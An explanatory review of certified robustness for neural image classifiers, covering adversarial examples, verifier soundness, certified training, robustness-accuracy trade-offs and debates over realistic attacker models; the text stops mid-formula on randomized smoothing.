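# The Limits of Certified Robustness for Neural Classifiers

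## What a robustness certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a fixed distance of a given one. Researchers developed certificates for neural networks in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers had tested most earlier defences only against known attacks, and many failed against stronger ones. A proof covers every attack within that distance, including those nobody has invented yet. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives in practice. The proofs take a lot of computation, they equate similarity with numerical distance, and some attackers have no reason to stay close to any known input.

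### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each pixel (or three, for a colour image). A neural classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. A greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so it corresponds to a point in a 784-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each digit, separated by decision boundaries.

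Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that decision boundaries run very close to ordinary images. They took a correctly classified image and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used an approximate numerical optimiser. For every network and image they tried, it found a misclassified image that a person could hardly tell from the original. One figure shows a column of altered photographs, all of which AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in a typical image file.

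Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The weakness was not limited to one training run, because the altered images also fooled, to a degree, networks they were not designed for. Szegedy and colleagues designed a set of images to fool one network and tested it on two others. The error rate was 26.2% in a network with different layer sizes but the same training images, and 5.9% in a network trained on entirely different images. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of that size.

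Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering the same fragility, which they had approached as a security problem. Szegedy and colleagues used the term "adversarial example" for a real image with a small change, which is the kind that certificates address. The term has since widened, and Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, note that it sometimes covers any input that leads a model to a wrong output, even when there is no original to compare it with.

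### Measuring the size of a change

To prove anything about small changes, one first has to say what "small" means. Most work on certificates uses an ℓp norm, a formula that turns a list of changes δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) into a single size. The two most common choices are:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length. The ball of radius ε around a point x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. In two dimensions, an ℓ2 ball is a circle and an ℓ∞ ball is a square, as *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) illustrates.

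A radius can be interpreted only alongside its norm, because ℓ∞ and ℓ2 can rank the same changes in opposite orders. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting all of them by 8/255, or eight brightness levels, is a change of 0.031 in ℓ∞ and about 1.74 in ℓ2. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 is a change of 1 in both norms. The second change is therefore about thirty times larger than the first in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2.

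### Local robustness, worked by hand

A classifier F is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if every input in the ball around x gets the same label as x:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x)

For a linear classifier, we can check this by hand. Suppose an input has two coordinates, a and b, and the classifier outputs "yes" when the score 3a − 2b + 0.5 is positive and "no" otherwise. At (0.5, 0.4) the score is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the label is "yes".

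Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, which is an ℓ∞ change of size ε. The most damaging move lowers a by ε and raises b by ε, which reduces the score by 3ε + 2ε = 5ε. The score therefore stays at or above 1.2 − 5ε. This is positive whenever ε is below 0.24, so every point in the square keeps the label "yes". At ε = 0.25 the attacker can reach (0.25, 0.65), where the score is −0.05 and the label flips. If the limit applies to straight-line length instead, the largest reduction is √(3² + 2²) × ε, or about 3.61ε, and the certificate holds up to a radius of about 0.33.

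Changes too small to see can add up in the same way in an image. With 784 pixels and a weight of 1 or −1 on each, an ℓ∞ change of 0.01 can move a linear score by 7.84. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the vulnerability of neural networks to this kind of linear behaviour.

### Soundness and completeness

Deep networks have no such simple formula, so a program called a verifier has to prove robustness. Li and colleagues define its task as finding, for each wrong label, the smallest margin anywhere in the ball, where the margin is the right label's score minus the wrong label's. If the smallest margin is positive for every wrong label, the network gives every input in the ball the right label. The verifier does not need the exact minimum, because a positive lower bound on it proves the same thing.

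A verifier can return one of three answers, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) sets out: it has proved local robustness, it has found a counterexample, or it has reached no conclusion. Write C(x) = 1 for the first answer and C(x) = 0 for the other two. The verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property:

C(x) = 1 implies that F is locally robust at x with radius ε

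A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Suppose a verifier for the linear classifier above used a cruder bound, assuming that a change of ε could lower the score by as much as 8ε. It would certify radii below 0.15 but reach no conclusion at 0.2, although the label is stable there. This verifier is sound but incomplete. Complete verifiers exist for many networks, but the computation they require grows steeply with network size.

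A certificate guarantees nothing if the method that issues it is unsound, and researchers have sometimes designed unsound methods by accident. A cascading ensemble passes an input down a list of classifiers until one of them certifies its own answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that the ensemble's certificates are unsound even if each member's are sound, because a different member may classify a nearby input and give it a different label. Rounding can also make certificates unsound. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) explains that a method's proof covers the radius it would give in exact arithmetic, not the one that a computer calculates. Some methods rely on random sampling and offer a weaker form of soundness: when an input is not robust, they withhold the certificate with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

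A certificate proves only that a label is stable, so a wrong label can be certified too. If the right answer at (0.5, 0.4) were "no", the calculation above would be the same and would certify a wrong answer across the whole square. Brau and colleagues add that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may resist every small change even though nobody can prove it, while a linear classifier always has an exact certificate, though its radius may be tiny.

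### Certification in training

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between applying certification during training, in an evaluation afterwards, and at run time.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its loss L, a number that grows as the scores favour wrong labels, over a set of inputs xᵢ with known labels yᵢ. Robust training replaces the loss at each input with the worst loss anywhere in the ball around it:

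minimise over θ the sum over i of [ the maximum, over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

Here f stands for the network's scores. The formula extends labels from known inputs to unknown ones based only on distance, so any input within ε of a training image should get that image's label. Computing the maximum exactly is impractical for a network of useful size. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes two substitutes. Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the worst point it finds, which underestimates the maximum. Certified training uses a bound from a fast verifier, which overestimates the maximum and so, unlike the underestimate, can be used to prove robustness.

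*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) shows the effect in two dimensions. Wong and Kolter trained two networks on labelled points scattered over a plane, one in the ordinary way and the other on the worst case within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.08. The ordinary network's decision boundaries cut through the squares around some of its training points, while the other network provably assigned a single label to each square. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, their method produced a network with a 1.80% error rate on unaltered test images and a proof that no attack within the radius could raise the rate above 5.82%. An ordinary network had a lower error rate on unaltered images, 1.07%, but an attack raised it to 81.68%.

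### Certification as an evaluation

A proof about training images does not carry over to images the network has never seen. Developers therefore run a verifier on test inputs that they kept out of training, and report the certified accuracy, the share of the n test inputs that the network both labels correctly and has a certificate for:

certified accuracy = (1/n) × the number of i with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ) = 1

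Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that keep the correct label under a particular set of attacks. True robust accuracy is at most this figure, because attacks can miss counterexamples, and at least the certified accuracy from a sound verifier, which can fail to prove that some robust inputs are robust.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) shows how far certified accuracy can fall below accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, networks from a new form of certified training classified 81.59% of unaltered test images correctly. With perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 2/255, they classified 70.62% correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and a verifier certified 64.43%. Their true robust accuracy on those images lies between the last two figures. De Palma also tested a network trained only against attacks. It did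 better on unaltered images (88.23%) and under AutoAttack (73.26%), but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 images De Palma gave it. These results don't show whether that network is nearly as robust as the attacks suggest or much less so.

Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy, averaged over the distribution that inputs come from, is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the radius ε. Their theorem assumes that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that the true label never changes within ε of an input. Estimating this average from a finite test set adds a margin of error. For 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the margin at about 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, provided that future inputs come from the same distribution.

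A robustness evaluation reports an average over many inputs. It proves something about a particular input only if that input falls inside a ball that the verifier has checked. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) states that local robustness covers a chosen set of inputs and gives no guarantee beyond them. For example, a certificate for one photograph of a car does not extend to a photograph of the same car from another angle, because the two images are far apart in pixel distance.

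### Certification at run time

A deployed system can instead check each input as it arrives. It returns the prediction if the verifier certifies it, and otherwise abstains and uses a fallback, such as a human reviewer. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) calls this online certification, as opposed to offline certification on a stored test set.

A certificate for the input a system receives guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε of it. If an attacker produced that input by moving an original image by no more than ε, the certificate covers the original too, so the attack has not changed the label. Wong and Kolter point out that checking inputs this way flags every adversarial example within the radius, along with some harmless inputs. The original label may still have been wrong, and the guarantee does not cover attacks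 that move the image further than ε.

Run-time checks also require a larger certified radius than an evaluation does. To guarantee an answer after any change of size ε, the original input needs a certified radius of about 2ε. In the linear example, the point (0.5, 0.4) passes an evaluation at ε = 0.15 because its certified radius is 0.24. An attacker can change it by that ε to (0.35, 0.55), where the score is 0.45 and the certified radius is only 0.09. The label is still "yes", but the system refuses to answer.

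## The case for certifying small perturbations

The main argument for certificates is that stronger attacks kept breaking defences that lacked them. Mangal and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse game and argue that a proof ends it within the certified radius. They also argue that small perturbations are worth ruling out even though attackers have other options, and that a robust classifier need not be less accurate.

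### Defences that stronger attacks broke

Some early defences tried to detect adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of these, and none withstood an attacker who knew how it worked. For each one, the attacker wrote a loss function that took the detector into account and minimised it with a standard optimiser.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why so many defences had looked strong. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction of change that raises the classifier's loss fastest. Some defences add a step that has no useful gradient, such as a filter that cleans the image before classification. The attack then stalls, although images that fool the classifier still exist. Athalye and colleagues ran the filter as usual but computed the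 gradient as if the filter returned its input unchanged. Because such filters alter images only slightly, this approximation was close enough to give the attack a usable gradient.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the attacker limits each defence had specified. Four of the seven had reported results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. Without added adversarial training, their accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9%.

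*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counted 18 defences that three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown to be less robust than reported. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) developed attacks on 13 more, all of which had passed peer review at leading conferences.

This record shows that the tests were unreliable, but not that every uncertified defence is weak. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, who found nothing to contradict its designers' claims. But nobody can tell from a test alone which defences will last. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to rule out all of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) says that, for a prediction by an uncertified defence, one can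 conclude at most that a specific attack found no adversarial example.

Certificates are also easier to refute than reported accuracy under attack, because a single counterexample inside the certified radius disproves a certificate. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that one more adversarial example does not disprove a reported accuracy, which already allows for some failures.

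### A lower bound on accuracy under attack

The theorem of Mangal and colleagues that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack has a short proof. Write F*(x) for the true label of x. An attacker is any rule, possibly a random one, that receives an input x and adds a change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. For every such attacker:

certified accuracy of F ≤ accuracy of F on the attacked inputs

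The two assumptions are that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true labelling F* is locally robust.

Take an input x that F labels correctly and that has a certificate:

1. F(x) = F*(x), because the label is correct.
2. F(x + δ) = F(x), because the certificate is sound and δ is within the radius.
3. F*(x + δ) = F*(x), because the true labelling is locally robust.
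4. Therefore F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ), so F is still right after the attack.

Every input that counts towards certified accuracy therefore also counts towards accuracy under attack. Inputs without a certificate can only add to accuracy under attack, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on it. Mangal and colleagues state the theorem with a strict "<", but they prove only "at most", and the two can be equal, since a classifier that is correct and certified on every input scores 100% on both.

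Suppose a classifier labels 850 of 1,000 images correctly, and a verifier certifies that 700 of those keep their label under any perturbation within a given radius. Certified accuracy is 70%. An attack that changes the labels of 60 of the 150 correct but uncertified images leaves an accuracy of 79%, and a developer without certificates might report that figure. A better attack could later change the labels of the other 90, but no attack within the radius can reduce accuracy below 70%.

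The proof assumes only that the true labelling is locally robust. This implies the other assumption, that inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart, because the point halfway between two closer inputs would lie within ε of both and would need both labels. The local robustness assumption matters most when ε is large. Suppose ε is big enough to turn some images of a 3 into an 8, and the attacker does this to 50 of the 700 certified images. The classifier still outputs "3", as its certificates guarantee, but the correct label is now "8". Accuracy could then fall to 65%, below the supposed minimum.

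The bound also depends on where the original inputs come from. The attacker in the theorem chooses the change but not the starting image. Someone who can pick the starting image could always use one of the 300 that are misclassified or uncertified, so the 70% average would offer no protection.

### Why start with small distances

Mangal and colleagues call resistance to small changes a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical, though they do not claim that it makes a system secure. Under any reasonable definition of robustness, a change that people cannot see should not affect the label, so a classifier that fails on such changes is not robust in a broader sense either. A classifier that passes may still fail on a rotated image or a disguise. This argument justifies small-perturbation robustness as a first test, but it does not establish how often real attackers would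 use small perturbations. Several of the attacks that Mangal and colleagues cite as security threats, such as eyeglasses that fool facial recognition and patches on stop signs, make visible changes.

Another of their reasons is that adversarial examples are a symptom of poor learning, whether or not anyone is attacking the network. They describe a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture, having learned from photographs in which dogs and tennis balls appear together. A network whose answer flips after an invisible change must also be relying on something irrelevant. But a certificate does not show that the network learned well. The tennis-ball classifier could be stable under every small change, because no small change removes the ball.

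Defenders choose numerical distance partly because the alternatives are hard to define. A proof needs an exact set of inputs, and Mangal and colleagues argue that no formal definition captures whether two images mean the same thing to a person. One could train a second network to assess similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a certificate that relied on the second network would then be unsound. This is a strong objection to learned measures of similarity in general, but it does not rule out exact definitions of particular changes, such as rotations of up to ten degrees. Nor is the ease of defining ℓp distance evidence that it matches human judgement.

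The same methods can also certify robustness to changes that are large in pixel distance. Every rotation of an image by up to ten degrees corresponds to a number between −10 and 10, and these angles form an ℓp ball even though the rotated images do not. A verifier can therefore bound the angle instead of the pixels, and researchers have certified robustness to rotations this way. Robustness carries over to other kinds of change less reliably than the methods do. Mangal and colleagues cite experiments in which ℓp robustness improved resistance to other changes, but Athalye and colleagues note that training only against ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness even under other distance measures.

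### Whether robustness must reduce accuracy

A guarantee would be less attractive if it always made the classifier worse on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which this is unavoidable. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η for label +1 or −η for label −1, where η is small.

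With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone predicts the label correctly only about 51% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then predicts the wrong label about 99.9% of the time, although each change is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in a feature.

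Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this problem. If a classifier's error on ordinary inputs is at most δ (here a proportion, not a perturbation), its accuracy under an attack of size 2η or more is at most 19δ. An input whose first feature indicates +1 while its weak features indicate −1 could be one of the 5% of −1 inputs whose first feature is wrong, or the result of an attack on one of the 95% of +1 inputs whose first feature is right. The two cases look identical, so a classifier that answers +1 gains 19 points of accuracy under attack for each point of ordinary accuracy it loses. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs, while one that uses only the first feature gets 95% on both. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution.

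Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, answered that real image collections are not like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. If the classes are at least 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around images with different labels can touch but not overlap.

| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
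|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets passed after Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from the last two. They then proved that when classes are separated, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an input by less than r, the input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, a separation of 0.212 would allow a radius of up to 0.106, more than three times the usual one.

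The two theorems are compatible because they describe different data. In the problem Tsipras and colleagues study, the classes overlap. Normally distributed features can take any value, so two nearly identical inputs can have different labels. Mangal and colleagues object that robustness makes little sense there, since the true label is not stable either, but they accept that a trade-off is unavoidable where classes are closer than 2ε. Which theorem applies to real inputs therefore depends on whether their classes are separated, and the measurements support separation only for curated collections. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of images cannot show that the whole distribution is separated.

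Separation in ℓ∞ is also a weak condition. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if any one of their 3,072 numbers differs by that much, which is likely for any two unrelated photographs. The theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can train it. The nearest-class rule requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a developer has only a sample.

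### Whether a robust classifier can be learned

Yang and colleagues found that current training methods produce classifiers that are robust mainly on their training images. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled about 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies the difficulty as learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

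One explanation is that robustness takes more data, even when the classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example with two groups of points in a plane. Many lines separate the groups perfectly, but only one has the largest possible robust radius, and finding it requires examples from the facing edges of both groups. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) quantifies the difference for networks that learn a task from labelled examples in their input. To get within a fixed margin of the best possible error, ordinary prediction requires one example, while robust prediction requires a number proportional to √d, where d is the number of features. The classes in this problem overlap, and the loss of ordinary accuracy remains even with unlimited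 data.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives a more favourable result that does not require separated classes. It bounds the distance between the decision boundaries of two classifiers, the one with the lowest ordinary error and the one with the lowest error under attack. If the classifier can take any shape, this distance is at most a constant times ε when the best boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε when it may have corners. The robust classifier therefore approaches the most accurate one as the radius ε shrinks. Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier proofs of a trade-off for linear classifiers, which are too simple to be both robust and accurate on some problems.

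Their guarantee is much weaker for high-dimensional data such as images. The constant typically grows with the number of dimensions, so a small ε does not by itself mean the boundaries are close. With a finite sample, the proof needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. In ten dimensions, at ε = 0.1, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. That many examples are sufficient for the proof, but real images may require far fewer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about a pessimistic result. If data are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, even a small set of errors can lie close to most points. Real images have much more structure, so the result is a warning and does not prove that robust image classification is impossible.

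### Training networks that are easy to certify

A classifier could be accurate and robust but too hard to verify. Defenders of certification answer that developers can choose a network that suits the verifier. Mangal and colleagues favour a method that uses a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how much the score can change per unit of distance. If a two-class score is s, no input change smaller than |s|/K can flip the label. In the earlier linear example, the score was 1.2 and K is about 3.61 in ℓ2, which gives the exact radius of 0.33. Once training has fixed K, computing a certificate takes little more work than making the prediction.

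For most networks this check is far too cautious, because the score changes more slowly near most inputs than K allows. This caution is avoidable in principle. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) proved that for any separated data there is a perfectly accurate and robust function for which the Lipschitz check certifies every input that is robust at the chosen radius. Such a function can use the distance to the decision boundary as its score.

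Common networks can only approximate this function because they are piecewise linear, meaning they consist of flat pieces joined at edges. Where a decision boundary has a corner, the points at distance ε from it form a curve, but the edge of the certified region consists of straight segments. The check therefore rejects some robust inputs near the corner. Leino considers a cube of width ε facing a right-angled corner. The check cannot certify any point in this cube. In two dimensions, 79% of the cube is within ε of the corner, but in ten dimensions only about 0.25% is, so nearly all the rejected points are robust. A larger network can approximate the curve more closely, but this takes more capacity than robustness requires.

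Recent work has begun to supply that capacity. Earlier networks of this type mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters. The layers in these networks use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it, so the limit on the whole network stays tight as layers are added. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 was up to 8% higher than for previous Lipschitz networks, and results were still improving with size. That radius is still small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, it allows each number to change by about 0.0026, which is less than one brightness level.

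Brau and colleagues believe such networks provide guarantees with the least computation of any current method, since a certificate takes a single pass through the network. More cautiously, *Position* (2025) argues that certification is still far from widespread deployment but could bring real security benefits in high-stakes uses if researchers solve its remaining problems.

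## The case that certificates address the wrong threat

Critics of certification mostly accept its proofs. They object that most certificates cover only inputs close to an ordinary one, while real attackers rarely have to stay that close. Gilmer and colleagues made this argument in 2018 about defences against small perturbations, certified or not. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* argues that users can also misunderstand what a certificate measures.

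### Five kinds of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues describe an attack as a game whose rules specify whether the attacker may choose the starting input and what the attack must preserve. They distinguish five cases, listed here from the least freedom for the attacker to the most.

| Attacker's freedom | Starting input | What the attack must leave intact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given at random | Everything a person could notice | No compelling example found |
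| Content-preserving perturbation | Given at random | The particular content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The appearance of a real input | Walking past a face-recognition camera and guards in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | Some payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

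In the boxing example, the attacker has to show one particular match, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates already make changes like these. In the disguise example, a group of banned people wants to get any one of its members past a camera that checks faces against a list. The guards do not know the faces on the list, so it does not matter how far a disguise departs from the face beneath it. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

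Most papers on defences assume that the attacker is given a random input and can add any change with an ℓp norm of at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues call these the standard rules and found them in well over fifty papers. The closest match to these rules in the table is the indistinguishable perturbation, but they could not find a real product or service whose attackers clearly needed one. Subtlety often helps an attacker, because it makes the attack easier to deny and may keep it unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who cannot find an invisible change that works can make a visible one, or start from a different input.

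### Easier ways to cause the same failure

Papers on adversarial examples often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues compare this with knocking the sign over. A subtle alteration takes effort and expertise, and may fail in different light, from another angle or on another classifier. Knocking the sign over works against every classifier and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of a self-driving car already have to plan for junctions where the sign is missing.

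The paper applies the same test to other common examples. A driver might alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a reading error would only send the photograph to a human reviewer. Covering the plate would defeat the reviewer too. A fraudster might alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger sum, but a bank teller who looked at it would reverse the payment, whereas a traditional forgery could fool both the machine and the teller.

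Mangal and colleagues give a reason to improve the classifier even when the rest of the system matters more. They cite studies of vision-based control systems in which a more accurate classifier allowed a stronger safety proof for the whole system. Networks trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. These findings support using robust training to improve general safety, but such training does not help a car that encounters a fallen sign.

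An attacker may not need to alter an input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. Robust training often makes these mistakes more common. An attacker submitting random CIFAR-10 images would need about five attempts on average to find one that De Palma's network with certified training misclassifies, and eight or nine for the network trained only against attacks.

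Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether robustness to small changes extends to large ones. They took the leading MNIST defence of the time, a network adversarially trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and allowed any change that left the digit readable. One attack changed only background pixels, leaving everything within two pixels of a bright stroke untouched, and fooled the network every time. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no knowledge of the network's workings and caused an error after a median of six attempts.

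That network had no certificate, but a certificate at radius 0.3 would not have covered these images. A larger radius would not have solved the problem, because the background changes were so large that a ball big enough to include the altered images would also contain images of other digits, which should get different labels.

### Where small changes are a realistic threat

Online advertising is a counterexample. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) studied ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. They replied directly to Gilmer and colleagues that the small-perturbation model is entirely appropriate in this setting. An advertising network can download the ad-blocker and inspect its classifier. It wants to get particular advertisements through, so it cannot keep trying different ones until one evades detection, and it does not want users to notice the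 change. Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual detectors with a 100% success rate.

Even here, an ℓp ball only approximates what the attacker can do. The attacker controls some elements of a web page, whereas a ball around a screenshot allows changes to every pixel. A verifier might therefore fail to certify a screenshot because of a change that no advertiser could make. The ad-blocker must also run in near real time, which rules out slow verifiers.

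Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, disagreed with its treatment of the test set attack. He argued that for security the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Small-perturbation attacks find errors reliably, and the same altered input often fools several networks. Developers should therefore weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect to be attacked.

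This gives a way to test the reply that partial protection is still protection. Suppose attackers supply a proportion p of all inputs. A robust network makes fewer errors overall if:

p × (errors prevented on attacked inputs) > (1 − p) × (errors added on ordinary inputs)

Wong and Kolter's certified MNIST network made 0.73 percentage points more errors than the ordinary network on unaltered images but at least 75.86 points fewer under attack, so it is the better choice once attackers supply about 1% of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a break-even point of 7.1% for another defence, tested on a different task against a ten-step attack. Both figures assume that attackers stay within the radius. If they knock over signs or submit unaltered images, the robust network still makes the extra errors but offers no benefit.

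There is little evidence about what attackers do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that the assumptions behind all six attack types it studied, including adversarial examples, hold for some systems in use. But it also found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is realistic, such as too many queries to the model. The survey measured opportunities for attack rather than how often attacks happen. Participants were recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so their answers may not represent industry as a whole.

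Other reviews are more sceptical. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public collection kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Some would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would have a reason to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and co-authors, who knew of no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade a system that detects intruders on computer networks.

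Gilmer and colleagues complain that the standard rules give attackers too little choice of input, whereas these findings from surveys and reviews suggest that researchers assume attackers have too much knowledge and access. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge both problems in the usual attacker, who can change every number in the input at will but cannot leave the ball. Restricting the choice of input leaves realistic attacks outside the guarantee. A certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, so assuming too much knowledge does not make it false, but developers may be making sacrifices for protection they do not need.

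### What a certificate measures

A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance from an input x to the nearest input with a different label:

r*(x) = the smallest distance ‖x′ − x‖ at which F(x′) ≠ F(x)

This definition includes neither the true label nor the origin of x, so a verifier can certify an input that an attacker has already altered. *Position* calls this problem the paradox of detection without distinction.

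The linear classifier from the first section shows how this happens. It outputs "yes" when 3a − 2b + 0.5 is positive, and its certified ℓ∞ radius at (0.5, 0.4) is 0.24. An attacker who changes both coordinates by 0.4 can reach (0.1, 0.8), where the score is −0.8 and the output is "no". An ℓ∞ change of ε moves the score by at most 5ε, so the new output has a certified radius of 0.8/5 = 0.16. A user who sees only the altered input gets a wrong answer with a valid certificate.

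*Position* takes the point to its limit with a constant classifier, which ignores its input and always returns the same label. No change to the input can alter that label, so every input is robust at every radius. A standard certification method would also certify all of them. Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's outputs over many copies of an input with random noise added. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two highest average scores are p₁ and p₂, the certified ℓ2 radius is:

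r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

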